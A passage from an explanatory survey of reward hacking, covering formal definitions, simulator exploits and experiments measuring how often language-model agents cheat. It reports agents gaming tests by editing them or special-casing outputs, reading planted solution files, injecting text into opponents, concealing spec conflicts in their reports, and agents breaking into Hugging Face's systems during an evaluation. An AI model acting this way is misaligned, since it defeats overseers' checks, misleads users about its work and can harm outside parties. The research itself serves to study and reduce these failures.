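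They also chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which Liu and colleagues point out is impossible when nobody knows it. In traffic, cutting the best chi-squared penalty on state-action visits to a quarter of its strength brought the hacking back, with a median return of about −54,000. But the strongest penalty they tried there, which the theory recommends for a barely correlated proxy, gave −1,850, better than the reference policy's −2,280. A cautious designer could have avoided the hack without seeing the true reward, though the improvement would have been smaller.

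The software also departs from the theorem because it estimates the ratio of visits, using a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies apart. Liu and colleagues found that this network had received too little training, so the agents still visited some states that the reference policy never reached. Training the network more thoroughly considerably reduced these visits in the environments where they occurred.

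### Which boat to compare with

In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that the reference policy represents the behavior the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behavior that supplied the data for a learned reward. For CoastRunners, this suggests using human racers as the reference, since OpenAI expected the score to reflect finishing the race. If the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, human racers who usually finish average close to 1, while the circling boat gets 0. Circling is therefore reward hacking, because its true return is lower than the reference policy's.

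A boat that steers at random and never finishes has a true return of 0, the same as the circling boat. Relative to the random boat, circling hasn't lowered the true return, so it isn't hacking. The definition doesn't even apply here, because the true reward never varies over the random boat's steps, which leaves the correlation undefined. If the true reward gives credit for progress, as in the table of invented numbers, the circling boat may even do better than the random one, since it gets as far as the lagoon.

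A beginner who finishes one race in ten has a true return of 0.1, so circling is again a drop in true return relative to that beginner. If harm is measured by finishing, circling does harm relative to exactly those players who sometimes finish. Stating this whole range is more informative than picking one reference policy.

The choice of reference policy also affects the repaired reward from the previous section, which adds 50 points for crossing the line. Its best policy circles for a while and finishes with 60 seconds left. If speed matters, this policy is hacking relative to racers who average 120 seconds left, but not relative to slow ones who average 40.

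The correlation requirement causes another problem when the true reward comes only at the end. If crossing the line earns no game points, the one step with a positive true reward has a below-average proxy reward, so the correlation is negative. Read literally, the definition then disqualifies the game score as a proxy for finishing, even for human racers. Potential-based shaping can spread the reward for finishing over the steps before it without changing how the true reward ranks policies, but it changes r and may reverse its sign. Two equivalent true rewards can therefore lead to different conclusions, which cannot happen under the 2022 definition. Someone applying the definition should probably use a version of the true reward that credits progress.

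### When a catalog entry names no reference policy

The master list has no column for a reference policy, so anyone formalizing an entry has to supply one along with the true reward. Sometimes the choice is obvious, as with GenProg, which started from a faulty sorting program. If that program sorted some lists correctly, replacing it with one that outputs an empty list made things worse.

Many other entries describe agents trained from scratch on tasks that no similar system had managed before. A randomly moving arm almost never stacks Lego bricks, so relative to that arm, flipping a brick does essentially no harm. The same applies to the NetHack agents that hallucinated the Oracle, if the reference policy is an earlier agent that never found it. The definition works best for systems that replace a working one, such as human drivers or an insulin controller. For agents learning a new task,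 it usually needs a human reference to give the verdict the catalog's compilers had in mind.

Researchers choose different reference policies even when they use the same environment. For the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues started from an agent trained on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same gridworld, but its reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes. An agent whose true return falls between those of the two reference policies would be hacking by one standard but not the other.

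That paper's method collects preferences between the agent's behavior and the reference policy's, corrects the proxy to match them, and retrains the agent. Once retraining no longer changes the agent's policy, the corrected proxy is provably not hackable relative to the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences based on how far each run falls short of optimal behavior, which is a lot to expect of people judging whole runs. The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy. In experiments, the method worked well even with a randomly initialized reference policy, but the theorem can't explain that success because it then guarantees only that the agent does no worse than random behavior.

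### Definitions that move or replace the reference policy

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use the agent's policy just before each update as the reference policy. Under their definition, an update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The two policies are then a misranked pair in the sense of the 2022 definition, but this definition also requires that training moved the agent from π to π′.

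This definition doesn't require anyone to choose a reference policy, but whether hacking occurred now depends on the path training took. If the boat learned to finish some races and then switched to circling, at least one update was hacking, but if it went straight from random steering to circling without ever finishing a race, none was. A catalog entry that describes only the final behavior doesn't show which of these happened.

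Their training method is meant to block such updates. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program forecasts how the agent would behave after training with and without it, scores both forecasts by the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data free of hacking. The researchers collected this data for the gridworlds in versions with the exploit removed, which requires knowing what the exploit is. The data largely serves the purpose of a reference policy, since it gives the agent examples of normal progress.

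*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes the use of a reference policy on two grounds. First, the reference policy is a free parameter, so doing worse than a very good one may not be harmful at all. Second, a single point of comparison gives no scale, so a policy barely worse than the reference counts the same as a disastrous one.

The paper's alternative uses two fixed points. The *baseline value* V∅ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the expected true return of a very simple course of events that is unrelated to what people want, for example one in which every state is random. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

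V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In the paper's example gridworld, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic, meaning it leaves people with half of what they would have had without it.

This works for an agent released into a world that people have already improved, but it is little help with most catalogued cases. A boat race, for example, starts with no earlier improvements for the agent to undo. Without an agent the boat sits still and never finishes, so V∅ is 0, and circling is no worse. If V⊥ is also about 0, the two ends of the scale are nearly equal.

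Game researchers often use another pair of fixed points, with random play at 0 and human play at 1. The paper rejects random play as a general baseline because random actions are harmless in some environments and destructive in others. But the scale works well for the boat race. The circling boat scores 0 on finishing, the same as a random boat that never finishes, and at least 1.2 on game points, since it beat the human average by about 20%.

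## From hackable to hacked: experiments in which the true reward is known

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. For an incident like the boat race to happen, training also has to lead the agent to the policy that is worse under the true reward, and the loss of true reward has to be big enough to matter. The 2022 definition doesn't cover either condition, and the catalogs can't show how often they are met. Researchers can find out by writing both reward functions themselves, training an agent on the proxy and measuring how much true reward it gets.

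### Nine proxies built by hand

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused, and in Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

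| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
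| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway, and the proxy reward was the average velocity of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping can produce a higher average. Suppose nine highway cars travel at 30 meters per second while one car waits, for an average of 27. If merging would slow all ten cars to 25, waiting scores higher, even though the passengers in the waiting car never arrive.

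Sudden drops like this one are hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions before many infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy did not measure.

The four proxies that caused no fall in true reward are negative cases of the kind the catalogs lack. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that all nine proxies are almost certainly hackable once policies can randomize, but larger networks earned less true reward on only five. This proportion can't be used to estimate how often flawed rewards fail in general, because the researchers chose the flaws.

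The result can also depend on how an agent becomes more capable. Pan and colleagues tested a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Making the network larger did no harm, but when they trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

Even when the true reward is known, researchers have to choose what it is. In the glucose task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency room visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would save enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, so it fails if the true reward is the patient's expected cost. But a doctor might well prefer that treatment, and Laidlaw and colleagues used health risk as the true reward instead.

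Pan and colleagues also checked whether hacking occurred only when the proxy was a poor match for the true reward. They took one policy from the first 1% of training and another from later, and measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs of each. The correlation was usually positive, even for proxies that led to hacking. The exception was average velocity as a substitute for commute time, where the correlation was negative.

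### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can first raise the true return and then lower it. Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A cleaning robot with two rooms, an attic and a kitchen, illustrates the idea. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning the attic and the kitchen, so the policies fill a square instead of the cube used earlier for three rooms. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. The proxy gives 2 for the attic and subtracts 1 for the kitchen, perhaps because cleaning the kitchen uses a lot of water. The robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, and training always moves its policy in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

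| Point in training | Attic | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reaches the edge | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first, the attic probability rises twice as fast as the kitchen probability falls, so the true return goes up. Then the robot reaches the edge of the square, where it always cleans the attic. From there, it can increase the proxy return only by cleaning the kitchen less, which lowers the true return.

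In a larger environment, the visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces instead of a square. Expected return is linear in the visit counts, so the steepest route runs straight until it reaches a face, then continues along that face. If the true return was rising on the first stretch, it can start to fall only where the route changes direction.

The true return can start falling only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions, is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are about 72° and 27°. Each new stretch of the route raises the proxy return no faster than the one before, because the route is turning away from the proxy's direction. This is why a fall in the true return becomes more likely as training continues.

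Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. They drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Nearly all the proxies must have been hackable over the full set of stochastic policies, so most of the hackable ones did not produce a fall. Small falls were much more common than large ones, and proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger falls.

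The 19.3% figure applies to random rewards, and designers don't choose rewards at random. It also counts only falls in true return, so it misses bad final policies reached without a fall. If the two-room robot starts out cleaning nothing, its true return rises steadily from 0 to 1, but it ends up with the same policy of cleaning only the attic.

### A rule for stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that the angle between it and the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that moving from policy A to policy B would lower the return on at least one possible true reward exactly when

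(proxy return of B − proxy return of A) / distance between their visit counts < sin θ × length of the proxy.

The length is the proxy vector's length, counting only directions in which policies can differ. The rule is to stop before the first such move.

In the two-room example, the proxy's length is √5, or about 2.24. With θ at 71.6°, the right side is 2.12. On the first stretch the proxy return rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. On the second stretch it rises by only 1, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is highest.

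The rule is conservative because it protects against every true reward within the angle. If the owner wanted the robot to stay out of the kitchen, with true values of [1, −1], the rule would still stop at the edge. The true return would then be 0.75, while further training would have raised it to 1.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of that reward, depending on the type of environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in worlds with random transitions but over 40% in grids with a cliff along one edge. The guarantee also fails if the designer's estimate of θ is too small. For most catalogued cases, nobody has estimated θ, and doing so would require knowing a lot about the true reward.

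### Tests that contradict the specification

More recent experiments use language models as agents. The researchers usually take models that are already trained, give them many tasks that contain an exploit, and count how often the models use it.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes its programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. Each task comes with a written specification and tests that check the code's output. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests to contradict the specification. In one puzzle, for example, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. They made two versions of each task, one with a single altered test and one that kept the original test and added a conflicting one. This gave 103 puzzles and 349 repair tasks in each version.

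Passing the tests is the proxy reward here, and meeting the specification is the true reward. An honest solution scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, and a cheating solution scores the reverse. Every task is therefore hackable by construction, even if the policy set contains only these two policies, and evaluators can recognize a violation without guessing the model's intentions.

The cheating rates still varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered test. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions prohibited it. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or created objects that evaluated as equal to any text.

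Instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. On puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt said only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When it also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the repair tasks, giving the models a way to quit and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

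In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven newer models 20 small tasks of the same kind. They told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 65% to 100% of theirs. When the researchers added a short instruction that the specification takes priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

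So the original rates partly measure how models handle an ambiguous instruction. But the ambiguity doesn't excuse all of the behavior. In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model recognized the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30% of its reports to the user explained it clearly. A user would want to know about the conflict whichever instruction was supposed to take priority. GPT-5 also cheated on 54% of the repair tasks even though Zhong and colleagues had told it to stop at flawed tests, so clear instructions don't always work.

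### Shortcuts that an agent can decline

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on games they could win honestly, such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, so they didn't have to choose between cheating and failing, as they would in an impossible task. The agents also had access to files containing shortcuts. In some games, a file held the answer. In others, the agent could find a bug in the game's code. The Wordle bug used letters from the secret word to fill in any guess that was too short. In two-player games, the agent could read the opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Software recorded when an agent used one of these shortcuts.

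The researchers tested 12 models in runs of three consecutive games. The models hacked in 17.2% of runs on average across the four kinds of shortcut, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate on one kind of shortcut didn't guarantee a low rate on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs in only 8% but read the opponent's instructions in 34%.

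The team also varied how hard the answer file was to find, using six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. A policy that opens the file exists at all six levels, so hackability can't explain the difference.

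Models generally hacked more when the game was harder, with fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in Tower of Hanoi. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, had found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. These results probably don't conflict. Making a solvable game harder makes honest play less likely to succeed, but an impossible task can't be passed honestly at any difficulty, so extra difficulty mostly makes cheating harder.

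Telling the models not to hack made them hack less often but did not stop them entirely, and threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference. In a separate experiment, models played ten Wordle games in a row, and a model that had used the answer file in one game almost always used it again.

### Planted solutions in programming tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied this method to 89 practical computing tasks. It added a folder named "admin" containing each task's solution and tests, and recorded any access to those files. The table shows how often five models accessed them under increasingly specific instructions.

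| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

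The second column is probably the most realistic, because a designer can ask an agent not to cheat but usually can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. That general request roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate went up.

The first column is harder to interpret. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. It's not obvious that this run was reward hacking, since reading the solution did no harm if the user only wanted working code. The recording software shows that an agent opened a file, but somebody still has to decide whether the designer would have objected.

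The researchers also ran four of these models on ImpossibleBench, where they cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the computing tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. A hack rate is therefore better treated as specific to a kind of task than as a measure of a model's general tendency to cheat.

### Measuring the size of the loss

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build statistical models and compared each model's score on a public test with its score on a hidden one. This comes closer than counting hacks to measuring how much hacking reduces the true reward.

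In one task, the data came in groups, such as all the readings from one device, and each group had its own random offset. The public test used the same groups as the training data, so an agent could greatly reduce its error by learning each group's offset. The hidden test used new groups, for which the learned offsets were useless.

Across three tasks and seven agents, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Warning agents against shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, a much smaller effect than in most of the programming experiments. In the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the hidden error was typically about 1.0 higher than the public error in hacked runs, and 0.01 higher in the others. The judges saw the hidden scores when labeling the runs, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their labels.

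The difference between the public and hidden scores can also grow without any loss of true reward. Suppose an honest model has an error of 1.2 on both tests. Adding the group offsets might reduce the public error to 0.2 and leave the hidden error at 1.2. The difference is now 1.0, which makes the public score misleading. But the model predicts new groups as well as before, so the true reward hasn't fallen. To measure a loss, the researchers would have to compare the hacked model's hidden score with an honest model's, much as the definitions in the previous section compare a policy with a reference policy.

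### Loopholes that nobody planted

In constructed tasks, unlike in the catalogs, researchers know how many chances an agent had to hack, including those it didn't take, so they can calculate how often it hacks. They also define the true reward, or what counts as a violation, before the experiment, which avoids the circularity of inventing a true reward after watching the agent misbehave.

The drawback is that researchers have to think of the loophole first, so a planted answer file shows how often agents take a known kind of shortcut but gives little evidence of how often they would discover a new one. In the experiment with the "admin" folder, an agent that exploited some other weakness in a task would count as not having hacked. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

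Ozer and Nti cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores.

In Riverraid, one of Pan and colleagues' proxies rewarded the plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally did better on both rewards, so the table above lists this proxy as harmless. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

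## Cases that exploit bugs in a simulator

The agents that froze the Riverraid plane relied on a bug in the game as well as a flawed reward. In many catalogued cases, the bug is the only problem, and the reward may be fine. The master list mixes reward hacking with simulator bugs, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, treats them as separate failures and suggests a different check for each.

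### How many entries depend on a bug

In the April 2024 copy of the master list in *Specification Gaming Examples*, 19 of the 62 entries depend on a fault in a simulator, game or other program. Two more depend on errors in a learned model of the world, for a total of 21, about a third of the list. I counted these from the short descriptions because the spreadsheet has no column for this.

| Where the fault is | Entries | Number |
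|---|---|---|
| Simulated physics | Aircraft landing; Ceiling; Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, twitching); Half Cheetah spinning; Hide-and-seek; Impossible superposition | 9 |
| Game or other software | Montezuma's Revenge (key, room); Player Disappearance; Qbert - million; Sonic; Strategy game beta testing; Superweapons; Tic-tac-toe memory bomb; Walking up walls; Wall Sensor Stack | 10 |
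| Learned model | Model-based planner; World Models | 2 |

Some cases clearly exploit a simulator bug. An evolved program for landing aircraft created forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, which gave it a perfect score. In a strategy game where losing programs were more likely to be deleted, several programs found ways to crash the game.

Five cases are doubtful. The reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge* may be intentional. It is unclear from the descriptions whether slipping through walls in *Sonic*, or wiggling over them in another game, was a bug. The spinning Half Cheetah caused an overflow error but may not have needed it. The tic-tac-toe player won by making its opponents run out of memory, which is arguably a weakness in the opponents. Without these five, the total is 16. Neither total includes the text generator whose reward had the wrong sign, because that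 bug was in the reward.

### Sliding, surfing and stopping fireballs

The self-intersection entry comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. A simulated figure made of blocks had to learn to walk in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe the figure hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The master list adds that one leg clipped into the other and produced "phantom forces". Neither account explains the forces, but physics simulators usually push overlapping objects apart. Creatures in another entry gained free energy from such a push by sinking into the floor between time steps.

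The surfing case is much better documented. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hiders earned 1 point for each step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, while seekers earned the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, but nobody scored during the first 40%, when the hiders could prepare.

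After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million games, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the shelter. This works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it grabs the box underneath it, the box moves too. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

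In the Doom case, the faulty environment was a neural network. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a version of the video game in which the player dodges fireballs and tries to survive for up to 2,100 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model.

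In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Those movements have no such effect in the real game. Unlike human players, the controller also received the learned model's internal state as an input, so it could find ways to manipulate it.

To make this harder, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's "temperature", a setting that adds randomness to its predictions. The table shows how many steps controllers survived on average.

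| Temperature in training | In the learned model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures looked nearly perfect in the learned model, but in the real game they did slightly worse than random play, which survived 210 steps. Raising the temperature made the learned model more random, which improved results in the real game up to a point. Beyond that, the model became too difficult to learn from.

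### A correct reward in the wrong environment

The 2022 definition compares two rewards in one fixed environment. In Doom, the researchers rewarded survival time, which was also what they wanted. The proxy and the true reward are therefore the same function, so the proxy is unhackable under the definition. The walker's reward is also unhackable if its designer wanted it to cover distance and rewarded it for distance.

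One way to fit these cases into a formal definition is to keep the simulator and write a true reward that penalizes the bug. Another is to keep the reward and compare the simulator with a second environment. The table applies both methods to the walker, using invented distances in meters.

| Policy | Distance in the simulator | Distance in the simulator, counting only steps with legs apart | Distance with corrected physics |
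|---|---|---|---|
| Slide on hooked legs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Sliding beats walking on the reward and simulator that the designer actually used. Either change reverses the order.

### Penalizing the bug

Changing the true reward works well if the bug can already be detected from the state. For example, the walker's joint positions can be used to determine whether its legs overlap. In the aircraft case, the simulator recorded huge forces as zero, so someone would have to add the correct values to the state before a reward could depend on them.

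The Doom case is harder because fireballs also disappear in normal play when they hit something. The state would therefore have to record whether the real game would have kept each fireball. Finding that out requires the real game, and anyone who has it can test the controller there.

This approach also requires knowing about the bug, which usually means writing the true reward after seeing the behavior. That seems harmless for the walker, because anyone who wanted a walking robot would have agreed beforehand that its legs shouldn't pass through each other.

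### Comparing two transition models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead fixes everything except the transition model. Write J₁ for expected return under one transition model and J₂ for expected return under another, with the same reward. The two models are *exploitable* on a policy set if it contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

This is the 2022 definition with transition models in place of rewards, and the terms *trivial* and *equivalent* carry over in the same way.

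The main result on reward hackability also holds for transition models. If the policy set contains an open set, any two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable. The set of all stationary policies meets this condition, as do the sets of near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies. Almost every imperfect simulator is therefore exploitable in this sense, just as almost every imperfect reward is hackable.

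The proof has to be different, because expected return isn't linear in the transition probabilities. It starts from the fact that expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. For any policy, we can therefore calculate which small change in those probabilities raises the return fastest under each model. There are two possibilities:

1. At some policy in the open set, the two directions differ. Some small change then raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, which gives a misranked pair.
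2. The two directions agree throughout the open set. They must then agree for all policies, because a ratio of polynomials can't follow one pattern in a small region and a different one elsewhere. The paper shows that the two models then rank all policies alike.

Like its counterpart for rewards, this theorem covers harmless bugs as well as notorious ones. The definition can also miss a bad simulator. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the learned version of Doom never fired, whatever the agent did, and a controller trained in it did worse than random play. A model in which every policy survives to the end is trivial, so it can't misrank any pair of policies and counts as unexploitable. The Doom model wasn't exactly trivial, since the average score of 2,086 shows that some runs ended early, but it probably gave nearly all policies almost the same return.

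The table of Doom scores also doesn't prove exploitation at a temperature of 0.5. Proving it would require running at least two policies in both the learned model and the real game, and the table gives only one policy's score in the model at that temperature.

### When one kind of error can stand in for the other

Any exploitable pair of transition models can be rewritten as a hackable pair of rewards. The paper builds the second reward from the difference between the two policies' visit counts, a construction that can also make almost any behavior look bad. In the simulator, the exploit then scores higher than the intended behavior under the original reward but lower under the new one.

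In theory, it is therefore always possible to construct a reward that penalizes the bug, but that reward guarantees the right order only for the two policies used to build it. For the walker, it would reward whatever positions and movements are more common in walking than in sliding, and it might rank a third gait wrongly.

The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing a left button, another gives 1 for pressing a right button, and the policies are "always left" and "always right". The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. However, the agent's state affects neither what it presses nor the reward it receives, so each policy receives the same reward under every transition model, and no simulator error could reverse the ranking. GenProg's empty list is close to this case, since the evaluation scored a finished program and nothing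 that happened afterward affected the score.

Rewards and transition models also differ when the policy set is finite. For rewards, a finite set almost always allows a proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The paper shows that transition models have no such guarantee. Its example is a world with two states, each with one correct action that earns 1. One policy always acts correctly, one always acts wrongly, and one acts correctly in only one of the states. If half the runs start in each state and γ is 0.5, the first two policies earn 2 and 0, while the third earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the transition model. Every transition model ranks the three policies in the same order, so every pair of models is equivalent.

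In this counterexample, even a very inaccurate simulator ranks the policies correctly. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't suggest that finite policy sets are dangerous. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets allow a simulator to differ from reality without misranking any policies.

Comparing two policies, the exploit and the intended behavior, may be enough to show exploitability in a single catalogued case. If the exploit does better than the intended behavior in the simulator but worse in reality, the models are exploitable on that set of two policies. For Doom, this requires two controllers and some time running them in the real game.

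### How far ahead a simulator is safe

Since exact agreement is so rare, the paper also defines a weaker version. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the two policies' values differ by more than ε under each model. Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the simulator is and how far ahead the agent plans.

The model error δ is the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured as the share of probability that they assign differently. It runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 1, for predictions with no overlap. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no pair of policies can be misranked by more than ε under both models as long as the horizon is at most

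H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

A tolerance of ε = 1 equals the maximum reward for one step. The formula then simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. Reducing the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101.

The proof uses a known limit on how much an error in the transition model can change any one policy's return. If the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, the difference between the policies' returns must change by more than 2ε from one model to the other. At least one policy's return must then change by more than ε, which the limit rules out within the safe horizon.

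A small example shows that the formula can't be improved. An agent gets a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. In one model, going left is safe and going right carries a 1% risk of falling at each step. In the other model, the risks are swapped. With a horizon of 11, the safe policy gets a total reward of 11 and the risky one gets 11/1.1 = 10, so the models disagree by exactly 1 about each policy, in opposite directions. With any longer horizon, they would disagree by more than 1.

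A long game requires a very accurate model. If the horizon is the full 2,100 steps of Doom and we tolerate misrankings of up to 100 steps, the model error must be below about 1 in 42,000.

Bugs like the walker's are worse, because δ measures the largest error anywhere, not the average error. If the simulator lets two legs overlap in one position where real legs always collide, δ is 1 even if the simulator is perfect everywhere else. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps with a tolerance of 1. The theorem therefore offers almost no protection against the physics bugs on the master list, and checking every state and action well enough to measure δ would already reveal those bugs.

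The actual harm may be much smaller than the theorem's upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and a model error of 0.81, the largest misranking was 0.66, while the bound was 8.79.

### Cases with no second environment

Only four of the 21 entries have an obvious second environment whose transition model can be compared with the simulator's. Two of them simulate real aircraft and real carbon atoms, and the other two are learned models meant to imitate environments that the researchers could also use directly. In most of the video games, the faulty program was the game that the agent was supposed to play. The Qbert scoring bug, for instance, was part of the actual game, so the simulator and its target are identical and there is nothing to exploit in the formal sense.

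Hide-and-seek doesn't have a second environment either, since nobody planned to use the agents outside the simulator. We could invent a corrected version of MuJoCo in which agents can push themselves only while touching the ground. Surfing would then fail, and a seeker that relied on it would do worse than one that searched normally. But people could reasonably disagree about which corrected version to choose, much as they could about which reward is the true one.

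Baker and colleagues list surfing and the hiders' defense against it as two of six strategies that emerged in training. They wanted to know whether competition would keep producing more complex behavior, and surfing is evidence that it did. But OpenAI, where most of the team worked, mentions in its post about the project that agents often exploit the physics engine "in an unintended way". Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted strategies that a person might try.

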